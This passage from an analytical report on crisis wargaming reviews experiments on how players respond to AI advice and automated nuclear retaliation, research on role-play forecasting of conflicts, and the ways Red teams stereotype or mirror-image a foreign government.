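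The participants' backgrounds also mattered. The AI researchers questioned whether the imagined systems were realistic, while the policy experts tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without the researchers. Real cabinets contain few AI researchers, so a real cabinet might ask fewer of the questions that made these participants cautious.

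### A rival's AI and an AI weapon

Players can also respond to AI that gives them no advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises that its Futures Lab ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had to protect an ally, Orange State, from Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The game was 1.5-sided, meaning that Purple's escalation followed a script.

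CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how far it had built AI into its decision-making. Their briefing packets were otherwise the same.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. CSIS found no significant difference between the group that knew about Purple's AI and the other group, in the kinds of response they chose or in how escalatory the responses were on average. In the second round, after Purple had attacked bases in Orange State, players also chose which part of Purple's military network to hit. The group that knew about Purple's AI talked about disrupting the systems that support decisions, to slow the crisis down. The other group preferred to hit weapons, because it was unsure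 what attacking the rest of the network would do. However, the difference in the targets they selected was not statistically significant.

The two groups did differ significantly in the third round, after Purple had struck Green State itself. Players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response, while the informed group chose limited strikes. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard in the hope of ending the fighting. Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

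The third-round result is weak evidence, but it suggests a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger game. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time even if the information had no effect. The players also discussed the crisis in shared rooms, so their 29 decisions were not independent.

CSIS goes too far when it says its findings run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups in its experiment faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing more about that AI. Testing whether a rival's AI makes players escalate would require a group whose rival had none, which CSIS lists as an improvement for future games.

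*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game in which players controlled the AI themselves. The players were 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation with China.

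On the first move, each team recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The options included letting the weapon operate fully automatically, using it only for automated targeting, and not using it at all. The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained. At the start of the second move, teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Teams then had to respond to China, and the researchers randomly varied whether it sought to escalate or wanted to maintain the status quo.

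China's posture affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The researchers also ran the game with language models in place of people, but that comparison belongs in the discussion of AI-only games.

The human result is worrying at face value, but it has other possible explanations. People whose reliance on a machine matched its accuracy should be readier to use an accurate weapon than an inaccurate one, as the cadets were readier to follow a well-tested source. However, a game with 48 teams can easily miss even a large effect. The teams may also have cared more about whether to risk a war with China than about the weapon's accuracy, which matters little to a team that intends to hold fire.

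The teams' general approach seems to have persisted. Of the teams that chose aggressive actions on the first move, 94% did so again on the second, compared with 65% of those that began with de-escalatory ones. The researchers didn't assign these approaches at random, so the figures show consistency but not what caused it.

### Handing over the launch decision

Players in these games were mostly wary of machines or indifferent to their details. The International Crisis War Game, the 115-team study by Schneider and colleagues, seems to be an exception, because some of its players chose to automate the use of nuclear weapons. However, that game was about cyberattacks rather than AI advice.

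The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber exploit against the adversary's nuclear command network, a vulnerability in their own network, both or neither. They described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words. In each case the attack had a high probability of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

Players reacted differently to these matching descriptions. The game's surveys showed that many of those with only a vulnerability became more cautious. Those with an exploit used it eagerly. In the harsher of the two scenarios, 82% of teams with only an exploit attacked the adversary's nuclear command network, as did 92% of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence.

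The attack rates alone don't establish that, because the briefing said the exploit would probably work and players had good reason to believe it. Teams that had no exploit provide better evidence. In the harsher scenario, a little over 30% of them planned an attack on the adversary's nuclear command network, although their handout stated that they had no access to it. Many made the attack central to their plan. These players must have already believed in cyberattacks before the game, or else misread the handout. The game had no referee to tell them that the attack had failed, so they faced no penalty for an impossible plan.

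This confidence accompanied riskier plans. In the harsher scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling or destroying the adversary's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 planned to use the cyberattack, 19 of them alongside attacks by other means. An unreliable tool is most dangerous in a plan like this, because an adversary whose weapons still work may fire them.

Some teams with a vulnerability looked for ways to retaliate even if their leaders lost contact with the nuclear forces. One way was predelegation, giving lower-level commanders authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons. In the milder scenario, a team ordered such commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the adversary about the order. Another team wanted its nuclear forces to operate autonomously. A third wrote of "dead hand orders", referring to a system that retaliates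 after an attack even if the leadership is gone.

Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to predelegation or automation, but they quote only a few plans and give no count, so the share is unknown. Predelegation doesn't imply trust in machines, since it moves the decision from one group of people to another. One player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged autonomy but also a return to analogue equipment, which doesn't suggest enthusiasm for computers. Some players, with hours to think and nothing real at stake, considered automatic retaliation a sensible precaution, but that doesn't establish what share of governments would agree.

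### Advice that players choose for themselves

In the game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025, the six players had AI assistants that could answer questions and draft text. Brennan and colleagues let the players choose from six preset temperaments for the assistants. The Pacifist favoured the least aggressive course of action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician concentrated on immediate problems, the Strategist on long-term outcomes, and the other two on details and the big picture, respectively. All the assistants ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

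The players used their assistants often, to get facts and explanations, compare courses of action, organise information and improve their written recommendations. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant seemed accurate, and the average rating for the experience was 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team reach their goals.

These results probably come from only four people. With six respondents, three-quarters would be four and a half people, and whole-number ratings couldn't average 4.25, but both figures are possible with four. It is also unclear what "accurate" means here. The scenario involved countries with fictional names, and Brennan and colleagues consider it an advantage that a language model can invent plausible details about them. A player can judge whether such details sound right, but often can't check them. Only one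 player, who had much more experience writing instructions for AI systems, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning.

An earlier trial with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, went less well. Some players became frustrated when it couldn't look up current events, and Brennan and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had shaped the players' expectations. The smaller model also tended to recommend diplomacy even when this didn't suit its assigned temperament. Someone who chooses an aggressive adviser may therefore get advice that reflects the underlying model's usual tendencies instead.

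Another drawback of letting players choose their adviser is that someone who already favours force can pick an adviser that does too, then treat its answer as a second opinion. Some players asked the Aggressor for military options and got a detailed list.

A workshop by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, raised a similar concern. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes groups that worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and the third kept these and added AI warnings about where bias might enter the group's decision.

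Participants reported that people accepted the AI's output when it supported what they already thought and tended to ignore it when it didn't. This was mostly their own account of how they and others would behave, given in a workshop that had asked them to look for biases, so it is not a measurement. But the pattern is plausible, and the sonar example shows why it would be harmful.

The officer's and the software's answers match on 66 of the 100 contacts, and 63 of those shared answers are right. The officer can therefore be about 95% confident when the answers match. When they differ, the officer is right only 21% of the time. An officer who becomes more confident when the answers match, but ignores the software when they differ, will still get just 70 contacts right, the same number as without the software. Even the 95% is too high if the software's designers built in the officer's assumptions,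 because the two will then tend to make the same mistakes.

One person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion within an hour, so neither term fully describes selective trust. Because an average acceptance rate would hide this pattern, researchers have to record what players thought before they received the advice, as Kahn and colleagues did with the aircraft.

Groups may make the problem worse. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) includes groupthink among the things AI would affect in an American crisis. Participants at the European workshop noticed that people tended to defer to whoever spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. If that person also reads out the AI's estimate, colleagues may find it hard to object to either the person or the estimate.

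### Why players reject advice but automate retaliation

Officials distrusted an AI's assessment of a crisis, while players in a different game were willing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The difference may come from the people and games studied, but the machines also had very different jobs, and the players were comparing them with different alternatives.

| Study | What the machine would do | What players could do instead | What happened |
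| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and colleagues | Identify an aircraft within seconds | Keep their own answer | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice |
| Wehsener and colleagues | Help leaders assess a nuclear crisis | Rely on human sources | Participants trusted human sources more |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Select targets or operate a weapon | Leave the weapon unused | Its accuracy had no detectable effect |
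| Schneider and colleagues | Retaliate if leaders could not | Risk losing the ability to retaliate | Some teams chose automation or predelegation |

An AI adviser has to judge uncertain things correctly, such as the adversary's intentions. Officials who doubt it can turn to human analysts, so they lose little by rejecting its advice. An automatic launch system has to recognise a condition that its owners have chosen and then carry out an order. Players may have assumed that the launch system's job was easier. They may also have forgotten that recognising a nuclear attack requires sensors and judgement, and that errors in these cause false alarms.

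Teams in the cyber game also feared having no working alternative to the machine. If an attack cut the link between leaders and weapons, a human decision might never reach the weapons. A player could therefore think the machine fairly unreliable and still prefer it to having no deterrent.

Some teams also delegated for deterrence, because they wanted the adversary to know that retaliation would follow even if the command network failed. An adviser that leaders can overrule does not serve this purpose. The threat is more credible because nobody can call it off, but that also makes it very dangerous after a false alarm.

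Time pressure probably matters too, but in a less obvious way than people often suggest. The cadets had seconds to identify an aircraft, and they mostly resisted bad advice. Teams in the cyber game had about three hours for two scenarios, and some planned for automation because they might later have no time to act, rather than because they were already in a hurry.

These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them against each other. Doing so would take a game that gives the same kinds of players both an adviser and an automatic system, with randomly varied time limits. It would also help to have the automatic system make a mistake, because in the cyber game no team that automated its nuclear forces had to deal with a false alarm on the next turn.

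### The missing experiment with an AI adviser

None of these games shows whether cabinets make different decisions when they have an AI adviser, which is the most practical question. No published game from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned some teams to have an AI adviser and others to go without.

Several games came close to isolating the effect of AI advice on people's decisions. In the European workshop, every group played the three rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice instead of the AI's warnings. All six players in the CIA's game had assistants, which left no players without one for comparison. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game from December 2023 in which a human-led council and an AI council each responded to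 Chinese pressure, but the game didn't test how people behave with AI advice.

In August 2025 Rautenbach called for experimental wargames that vary whether players have AI decision support. According to his European Leadership Network profile, he is using such games in his doctoral research on nuclear crises. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, which could also test what happens when an organisation tells people in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than they should.

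The designers would need to control whether the adviser was correct, as well as which teams had one. If they only gave half the teams an adviser, and those teams used force more often, they could not tell whether the adviser had misled the teams or had told them something true that justified force. They could control correctness for advice on whether the submarine is still behind Maren's frigate, but not on whether Maren should recall the frigate, because that question has no agreed right answer.

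A game could give some teams a correct estimate of the submarine's position, some a wrong one and some none. Half of the estimates could carry the name of a human analyst, to separate distrust of machines from distrust of advice in general. Every team would also have a sonar report that contradicted the wrong estimate. A team that followed the wrong estimate without looking at the report would make an error of commission.

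Measuring errors of omission would require another group, whose software gives no alert while the sonar report shows a submarine closing in. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their survey couldn't measure this kind of error, and none of the games measured it either. Errors of omission may be the more important kind for nuclear warning, because officials spend nearly all their time watching a system that has raised no alarm.

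## Who plays whom: role assignment and its effect on outcomes

A game with an AI adviser still needs people to play Maren's cabinet and Tolvia. Assigning roles involves four choices: who the players are, which office and country they play, what goals their briefing gives them, and how free they are to pursue those goals. Organisers may make all four at once by inviting whoever is available and handing out roles, but any of them can change the outcome.

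Ian Sullivan, who has commanded Red in nine American military wargames, gives an example in *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (2024) of how the choice of player can change a game. He writes that the US government played Ivy League '82, a game about a sudden Soviet nuclear attack, once with a stand-in president and once with Ronald Reagan as himself. Reagan refused to board the airborne command post and insisted on managing the crisis from the White House, which upset the plans for keeping the government running. Planners learned from the game that a president might refuse to leave, though a single case can't establish how often presidents would.

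The offices represented in a game also affect its outcome. In a more recent game, Blue's planners wanted to strike a nuclear-armed enemy quickly but had to wait, because a senior political appointee playing the national leadership had kept the authority to approve the strikes. He told them afterwards that he needed time for the gravest decision a president could face. Without that role in the game, Blue would presumably have struck at once.

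A player can also lack the experience a role requires. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a catalogue of the ways military games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) think a former ambassador could reasonably play the US president in a game about reorganising NATO, but a junior naval officer probably couldn't. They warn that players in jobs above their experience drift towards the level they know. Ship's captains playing the Maren cabinet might therefore spend their time on how to handle the frigate rather than on cabinet decisions.

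Merely assigning people a role can change how they judge the same facts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which half the participants learned they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute and half the defendant. Everyone then read identical material and estimated a fair judgement. The two groups gave different estimates, and each interpreted the material in its own side's favour. A player assigned to Tolvia will probably start to find its claim to the strait persuasive before control says anything about Tolvia's aims.

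### Role-players, game theorists and guessing

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether people acting out a conflict would reach the same decision as the real parties. He used real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and gave each participant a description and a list of possible decisions.

Some participants, mostly students, read a description of the conflict and chose the most likely decision using their own judgement. Game theorists did the same by email, with no time limit. The role-players, also mostly students, each received one role and then read the description. They met in groups, with one person per role, and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. A forecast counted as correct if it matched what actually happened.

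Across the six conflicts in the 2002 study, 64% of role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% for game theorists, 28% for unaided judgement and an expected 27% for choosing at random. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) left out one of these conflicts because it had no opposing party present, and added three new ones.

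| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists seek state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
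| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or one in 256. The results for individual conflicts are much less certain, because each has only 10 to 22 role-plays. With 10 role-plays and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

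The role-players do even better when judged by their most common answer for each conflict, which was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Before talks on the subject, Green and his collaborator Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. The median guesses favoured the game theorists, at 50% compared with 40% for student role-players.

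Of the eight disputes, the one between Iraq and Syria most resembles a crisis wargame. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind its new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Iraq could declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria could release more water. Nine of the ten groups of role-players ended with Syria releasing water, as it did in reality. But six of the eight game theorists also predicted this, so the case is weak evidence about which method is better.

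It was also the only conflict in which war was at stake, and it ended peacefully. The role-players weren't simply inclined to settle, since 60% of the groups in the football dispute ended with a long strike, as the real dispute did. But these studies don't show whether role-players would also predict a war.

### Few cases, student players and the choice of conflicts

In separate commentaries on Green's first study, Erev and colleagues and Goodwin suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. In response, Green chose new conflicts of the types that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as disputes over shared resources and responses to a new competitor. The game theorists improved from 26% correct on the five earlier conflicts to 39% on the three new ones, compared with 63% for the role-players on the new conflicts.

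The choice of conflicts is a related problem. Unaided judges did much worse than guessing in three of the eight, as one would expect if researchers had picked conflicts partly for their surprising outcomes. Such a selection would make ordinary judgement look worse than it usually is. In Green's data, however, the game theorists averaged 49% and the role-players 73% on the four conflicts that the game theorists found easiest, and 13% and 51% on the hardest four. The role-players' advantage therefore doesn't depend on the surprising cases, though it is larger there.

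Green concedes that eight conflicts is a small sample and that he can't show they are representative. There is no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, so he tested game theorists' predictions rather than game theory itself. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. Every method used the same list, so this shouldn't favour role-play, but a forecaster facing a live crisis has no list written with hindsight.

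It was the students who did well, which weakens the objection to using them. It is still unclear whether better-matched players would do better. In eight groups in the steel company case, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the technical roles to people good with numbers. Five of these groups were correct, as were five of the nine other groups.

He also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Most students settled within an hour, but neither experienced group had agreed after an hour and a half, when Green stopped them. Both then correctly predicted the real settlement. Two groups are too few to support a conclusion about accuracy, but they suggest that experienced players can bargain quite differently from students and still come to the same outcome.

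A bigger weakness is that the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. In 2005 Green could find no comparable research apart from his own and Armstrong's. Armstrong's commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that Green's design favoured the game theorists and that role-play's true advantage is probably larger than Green found. He may be right, but he is hardly neutral, since he collected much of the early role-play data himself.

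### Interacting in a role and imagining one

People often try to predict what an adversary will do by imagining its point of view. Green and Armstrong tested this in *Role Thinking* by asking participants to predict the decision in each of nine conflicts after thinking through how each party would see the situation. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

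One likely reason is that a person imagining both governments knows more than either would. They would know when Maren had offered talks, so they wouldn't mistake the offer for a reaction to Tolvia's exercise, as Red did. They also wouldn't get angry with the other side or lose an argument with a colleague. Green similarly explains that acting out a conflict represents it more realistically than analysing it does.

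The conflict that Green dropped from his second study fits this explanation. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product, and nobody played the consumers or the regulator. Role-players predicted the decision correctly 76% of the time and game theorists 84%, so role-play lost its advantage without an opposing party. This is only one case, and the board members still argued among themselves.

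The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of interaction. A role-play also uses several people, gives each of them only one party to think about, and may take longer. A cleaner test would give two groups the same roles, one per person, and the same amount of time. People in one group would write down their decisions alone, while those in the other would meet.

Even so, the result matters for how organisers play the adversary. An official who explains at a tabletop exercise what Tolvia would do is imagining a role, and so is a designer who writes Red's moves in advance. A script makes it easier to compare different plays of the game, but it reflects one person's idea of the adversary, and in these studies such ideas were little better than guesses.

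However, Green's participants didn't know which conflict they were looking at, so a specialist on Syria couldn't use what they knew about its government. The studies therefore show that acting out a conflict works better than thinking about it when nobody has special knowledge of the parties, whereas a government usually has some.

### Whether experts play differently

In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight conflicts. They report that the experts did little better than the novices, and that neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

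For an experimental wargame, it matters more whether experts and amateurs *respond* alike when researchers change something. In a 2022 meta-analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from experiments that researchers ran on both political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and ordinary people. The two groups differed significantly in 39 of the effects (24%), but 162 tests would produce about eight significant differences by chance alone. After a correction for this, 19 differences (12%) remained significant.

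That is weaker support for using amateurs than it seems. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result but found that few of the experiments had affected anybody. If a change in the scenario affects neither ministers nor students, the two groups will look alike whatever their real differences. Elites and the public differed in 43% of the 28 effects that were significant for the public, and in 63% of the 30 that were significant for elites.

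These higher figures are probably overestimates, because significant results from small elite samples tend to be exaggerated, and this makes the gap look wider. The true value may well lie between 12% and 63%, a range too wide to settle whether amateurs can stand in for officials.

Guntermann and Lenz also compared the choices of elites and the public when researchers had changed nothing, and found a correlation of 0.87. This is more encouraging for games with amateur players, and it agrees with SIGNAL, where players' experience made little difference. However, surveys and a simple online game leave out much of what experts know, such as how long a frigate takes to get ready or which ministry will object.

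Experts can also be wrong about the people they are supposed to understand. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses seven paired surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official playing Maren's prime minister might bring a mistaken idea of what voters will accept, and the other officials might not notice because they share it.

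### Real countries and invented ones

Naming real countries lets players use what they know about them. Someone playing China in a Taiwan crisis may know its military doctrine, its past crises and the disagreements within its government, none of which would fit in a briefing. An organiser who wants to test a plan against a particular country can hardly avoid naming it.

The drawback is that players bring expectations as well as knowledge, including fixed images of how that country behaves. Two players with the same briefing may play China differently because one draws on years of study and the other on the news. Real names can also make people uncomfortable. Green used the actual names in the nurses' dispute but changed them after a participant objected to playing a real person and withdrew.

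Invented countries give everyone the same starting information, which makes plays easier to compare. They also keep out some of the players' prior beliefs, which is why SIGNAL's map resembled nowhere real. But specialists then lose most of their advantage, and the adversary has only the history, interests and fears that the designer wrote down. An invented name may not hide much. Some players who read that a large rising power claims a nearby island will think of China, and the organisers won't know which players did.

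Green's water dispute scenario combined the two approaches. Green renamed Syria "Midistan" but took the dam, the troops and the choices from the real crisis, so he could check the players' decisions against what happened. This only works for past conflicts obscure enough that players won't recognise them.

Organisers could measure the effect of a name by giving every team the same briefing and randomly calling the adversary China for half of them and the fictional Tolvia for the rest. If the China teams used force more often, the name would be the cause. The result wouldn't show which group had played more realistically, because the extra force could come from knowledge of China or from prejudice. Asking players to explain their moves would help distinguish the two.

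### How Red is briefed and staffed

Sullivan's account shows how much preparation a serious Red team needs to play a real adversary. Experts from military and civilian intelligence agencies support the Red commander, who has to know the adversary's weapons, doctrine and aims, and how it has used its forces in training and in regional crises. The commander then has to turn this knowledge into a campaign. In one game Sullivan describes, Blue assembled a huge fleet for an invasion. Red concentrated its missiles on the amphibious ships, which can land troops on a beach, and the remaining transports needed a working port.

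He asks Red to fight in the adversary's style and to give Blue the fight it needs to learn. These aims can conflict, because the hardest opponent for Blue may be one that takes risks the real government would never take. A briefing therefore has to specify which aim matters more. Otherwise one Red commander will play to win and another will follow published doctrine, and the organisers may mistake the difference between the commanders for a finding about the adversary.

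Some of Red's advantage also comes from practice. Sullivan had played in twelve wargames in five years, while many Blue players were trying out their war plans in a game for the first time. General John Hyten, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of another game that a Red team which had studied the United States for 20 years "just ran rings around us". Red's wins are therefore a good reason for Blue to practise more, but weaker evidence that the real adversary would win.

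Wargamers also disagree about who belongs on Red. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) recommends that sponsors and other interested parties play Red, and never Blue or the referee. This makes it harder for a sponsor to steer its own plan to victory. But a sponsor may know far less about the adversary than Sullivan's intelligence experts do, so this gives up some realism to reduce a conflict of interest. Putting the sponsor's people on a Red team led by a specialist would be a sensible compromise.

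### Millennium Challenge 2002

This preparation is of little use if Red can't act on it. In 2002 US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a very large exercise meant to validate a new way for the American services to fight together. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red. Early in the game he sank much of Blue's fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The controllers restored the sunken ships and restarted play with tight restrictions on Red.

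Van Riper gave up command of Red partway through and complained publicly that the organisers had scripted the result. Sullivan largely agrees, saying that the command's leaders refused to accept the flaws Red had exposed, told themselves that such a thing could never happen, and ended up with a public relations disaster.

The command denied rigging the exercise. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart by saying that if Blue's forces had stayed dead, they would have had nothing to do for the remaining days, and that the exercise had other things to test.

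Pace's argument is a good reason to restart the game, but not to treat the later results as support for the new way of fighting. Red's first attack was evidence that the concept could fail, if the simulation modelled the boats and missiles realistically. The restarted game could still train Blue's staff and show how the later stages might go if the fleet survived. It couldn't show that the fleet would survive, because the controllers had decided that it would.

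Restricting Red is sometimes justified. Controllers have to stop physically impossible moves, and experimental games often need a scripted Red. But when a game is meant to find weaknesses in a plan, Red's freedom is what makes it worth running. Weuve and colleagues warn against undocumented interventions by controllers and against simply declaring that a game has validated a concept. Joint Forces Command could have restarted the game and still followed this advice by reporting the sunken fleet as the result of one game and everything after it as the result of another, with the restrictions on Red listed at the top.

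## Stereotyping and mirror-imaging when people play a foreign government

A Red team with complete freedom can still portray its country inaccurately. Its players have to decide what the foreign government wants, knows and fears, and any player, human or language model, can get this wrong in four ways.

In stereotyped play, a player works from a fixed image of a country's national character, so Red's moves respond too little to circumstances. In mirror-imaging, the player gives the adversary their own side's aims, information and reasoning. In caricature, the player exaggerates a real trait of the government until nothing else about that government matters. A player can also follow the adversary's published doctrine as a script, even where the real government would depart from it. Weuve and colleagues advise special preparation for Red players because they can either mirror-image or follow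 accepted doctrine too rigidly.

The phrase "mirror image" also has an older meaning, in which two sides hold the same hostile image of each other. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, traces it to Urie Bronfenbrenner, a psychologist who visited the Soviet Union and wrote in 1961 that Russians' distorted picture of Americans was curiously similar to Americans' picture of them. In a wargame, players with such an image would be stereotyping the other side rather than mirror-imaging.

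### One decision and four wrong moves

Suppose Maren's frigate has found Tolvia's submarine. Blue offers, through a neutral embassy, to stop escorting tankers if Tolvia recalls the submarine and leaves the tankers alone. Red has until dawn to answer.

A specialist on Tolvia could tell Red that Tolvian governments have twice rejected foreign demands in public and then quietly met most of them, and that the coastguard boarded the tanker without asking the president. The navy wants the submarine to stay, but the finance minister is worried about fuel imports, which come through the same strait. Under Tolvia's naval doctrine, commanders must put coastal missiles on alert when an enemy detects one of their submarines. With this advice, Red might sensibly denounce the offer on television and order the submarine home that night.

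| Error | Red's reasoning | Red's move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped play | Tolvians are proud and never back down | Reject the offer and send a second submarine |
| Mirror-imaging | The offer is fair, and Maren would take it | Accept in public and propose a joint statement |
| Caricature | Tolvia hates to be seen giving way | Expel Maren's ambassador and parade the tanker's crew on television |
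| Doctrine as a script | The manual says to alert the missiles | Alert the missiles and leave the offer unanswered |

The caricature is the hardest of these to spot because Tolvia does resist foreign demands in public. The player has left out the quiet concessions that followed. Doctrine is also real evidence, but the navy wrote this doctrine for its commanders, and it doesn't cover a president's reply to a diplomatic offer.

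Mirror-imaging can also produce a rational actor with no history, party or rivals. Jones (2023), in *Is understanding 'strategic culture' important in wargame design and play?*, quotes the political scientist Jack Snyder, who objected in 1977 to treating Soviet leaders as just "generic strategists who happen to be playing for the Red team". He wanted analysts to see them as politicians and bureaucrats with their own habits in a crisis. A player who tries to imagine a generic strategist will probably imagine someone trained as they were.

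Abbe describes a study by Daniel Ames and colleagues in which American adults said they preferred to reduce military activity in the South China Sea but generally thought Chinese citizens preferred to escalate. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume Chinese citizens shared their preferences, while those who felt little similarity were more likely to stereotype Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate. Telling a Red team that the adversary "doesn't think like us" may therefore replace mirror-imaging with a stereotype. In another study Abbe cites, American adults estimated Chinese values more accurately after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student.

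### When a generalisation counts as knowledge

Red can't play a government without generalising about it. Abbe accepts that describing cultural differences may encourage stereotypes, but argues that generalisations are still a better starting point than projecting one's own views. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) argue in *Perspective Mistaking* that relying less on a stereotype improves a judgement only if the stereotype was misleading. A person facing a wild tiger, for example, gains nothing by ignoring what they believe about tigers.

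A belief such as "Tolvian governments reject foreign demands in public" can therefore be knowledge for one player and a stereotype for another. It is knowledge if the player can name the cases behind it, knows roughly when it fails, and would give it up if the evidence contradicted it.

A small calculation shows why that last condition matters. Suppose a player thinks there is an 80% chance that Tolvia would reject Maren's offer, or odds of 4 to 1. Control then announces that Tolvia has only ten days of fuel left. If the historical record suggests that such shortages are four times as common when Tolvia gives way as when it holds firm, the player should lower the odds of rejection to 1 to 1, or 50%. A player who began at 100% would stay there whatever control announced. Players who rely on a stereotype behave as if they had started at 100%, although few would claim to be certain if asked.

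Generalisations about a country's people may also not apply to its government. Much of the research Abbe reviews on Chinese and American thinking tested students and other members of the public. In one experiment, people followed a partner's instructions to move objects, some of which the partner couldn't see. American students failed to allow fully for the partner's view in 24% of trials, while Chinese students almost always allowed for it. Yet a study with a similar task found similar biases in British and Taiwanese adults. Even a solid difference between students would be weak evidence about a government, which has an intelligence service, rival ministries and a leader who may be nothing like the average citizen.

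Generalising from an institution to its members is risky too. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led occupation authority purged senior members of the Ba'ath Party. Abbe attributes the purge partly to a belief that these members must be loyal to Saddam Hussein, and says it made a stable transition much harder. She calls the mistake a single-motive fallacy and warns against repeating it with Chinese soldiers, some of whom may join the Communist Party mainly to advance their careers.

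### Two Red players who make the same move

Suppose Vera and Hugh each play Tolvia in separate runs of the game. Both reject Maren's offer and send a second submarine. Vera says that Tolvians respect only strength. Hugh says that the president can't be seen to retreat before a party congress on Friday, and that sending a second submarine will get the navy to agree to the tanker's release next week.

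Four questions help to show whether either of them is playing a stereotype:

- Does the play change with circumstances? Control asks what each would do if the congress had already ended. Vera would make the same move, while Hugh would recall both submarines.
- Does it allow disagreement inside the government? Hugh can say who opposed the second submarine and what would bring them round. Vera's Tolvia has only one opinion.
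- Can it surprise its author? Hugh began the day sure that he would keep the tanker, then found that he needed to trade it. Vera could have written all her moves before breakfast.
- Would a specialist on Tolvia, or a Tolvian, recognise it? Either might recognise the move in both games, but they would probably find only Hugh's reasons familiar.

Vera does badly on all four, even though her move was the same as Hugh's and may be what Tolvia would do. An analyst who recorded only the moves would have counted two identical results. Control should therefore ask for Red's reasons before it adjudicates. Weuve and colleagues quote an estimate by their co-author Stephen Downes-Martin that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone captures it immediately.

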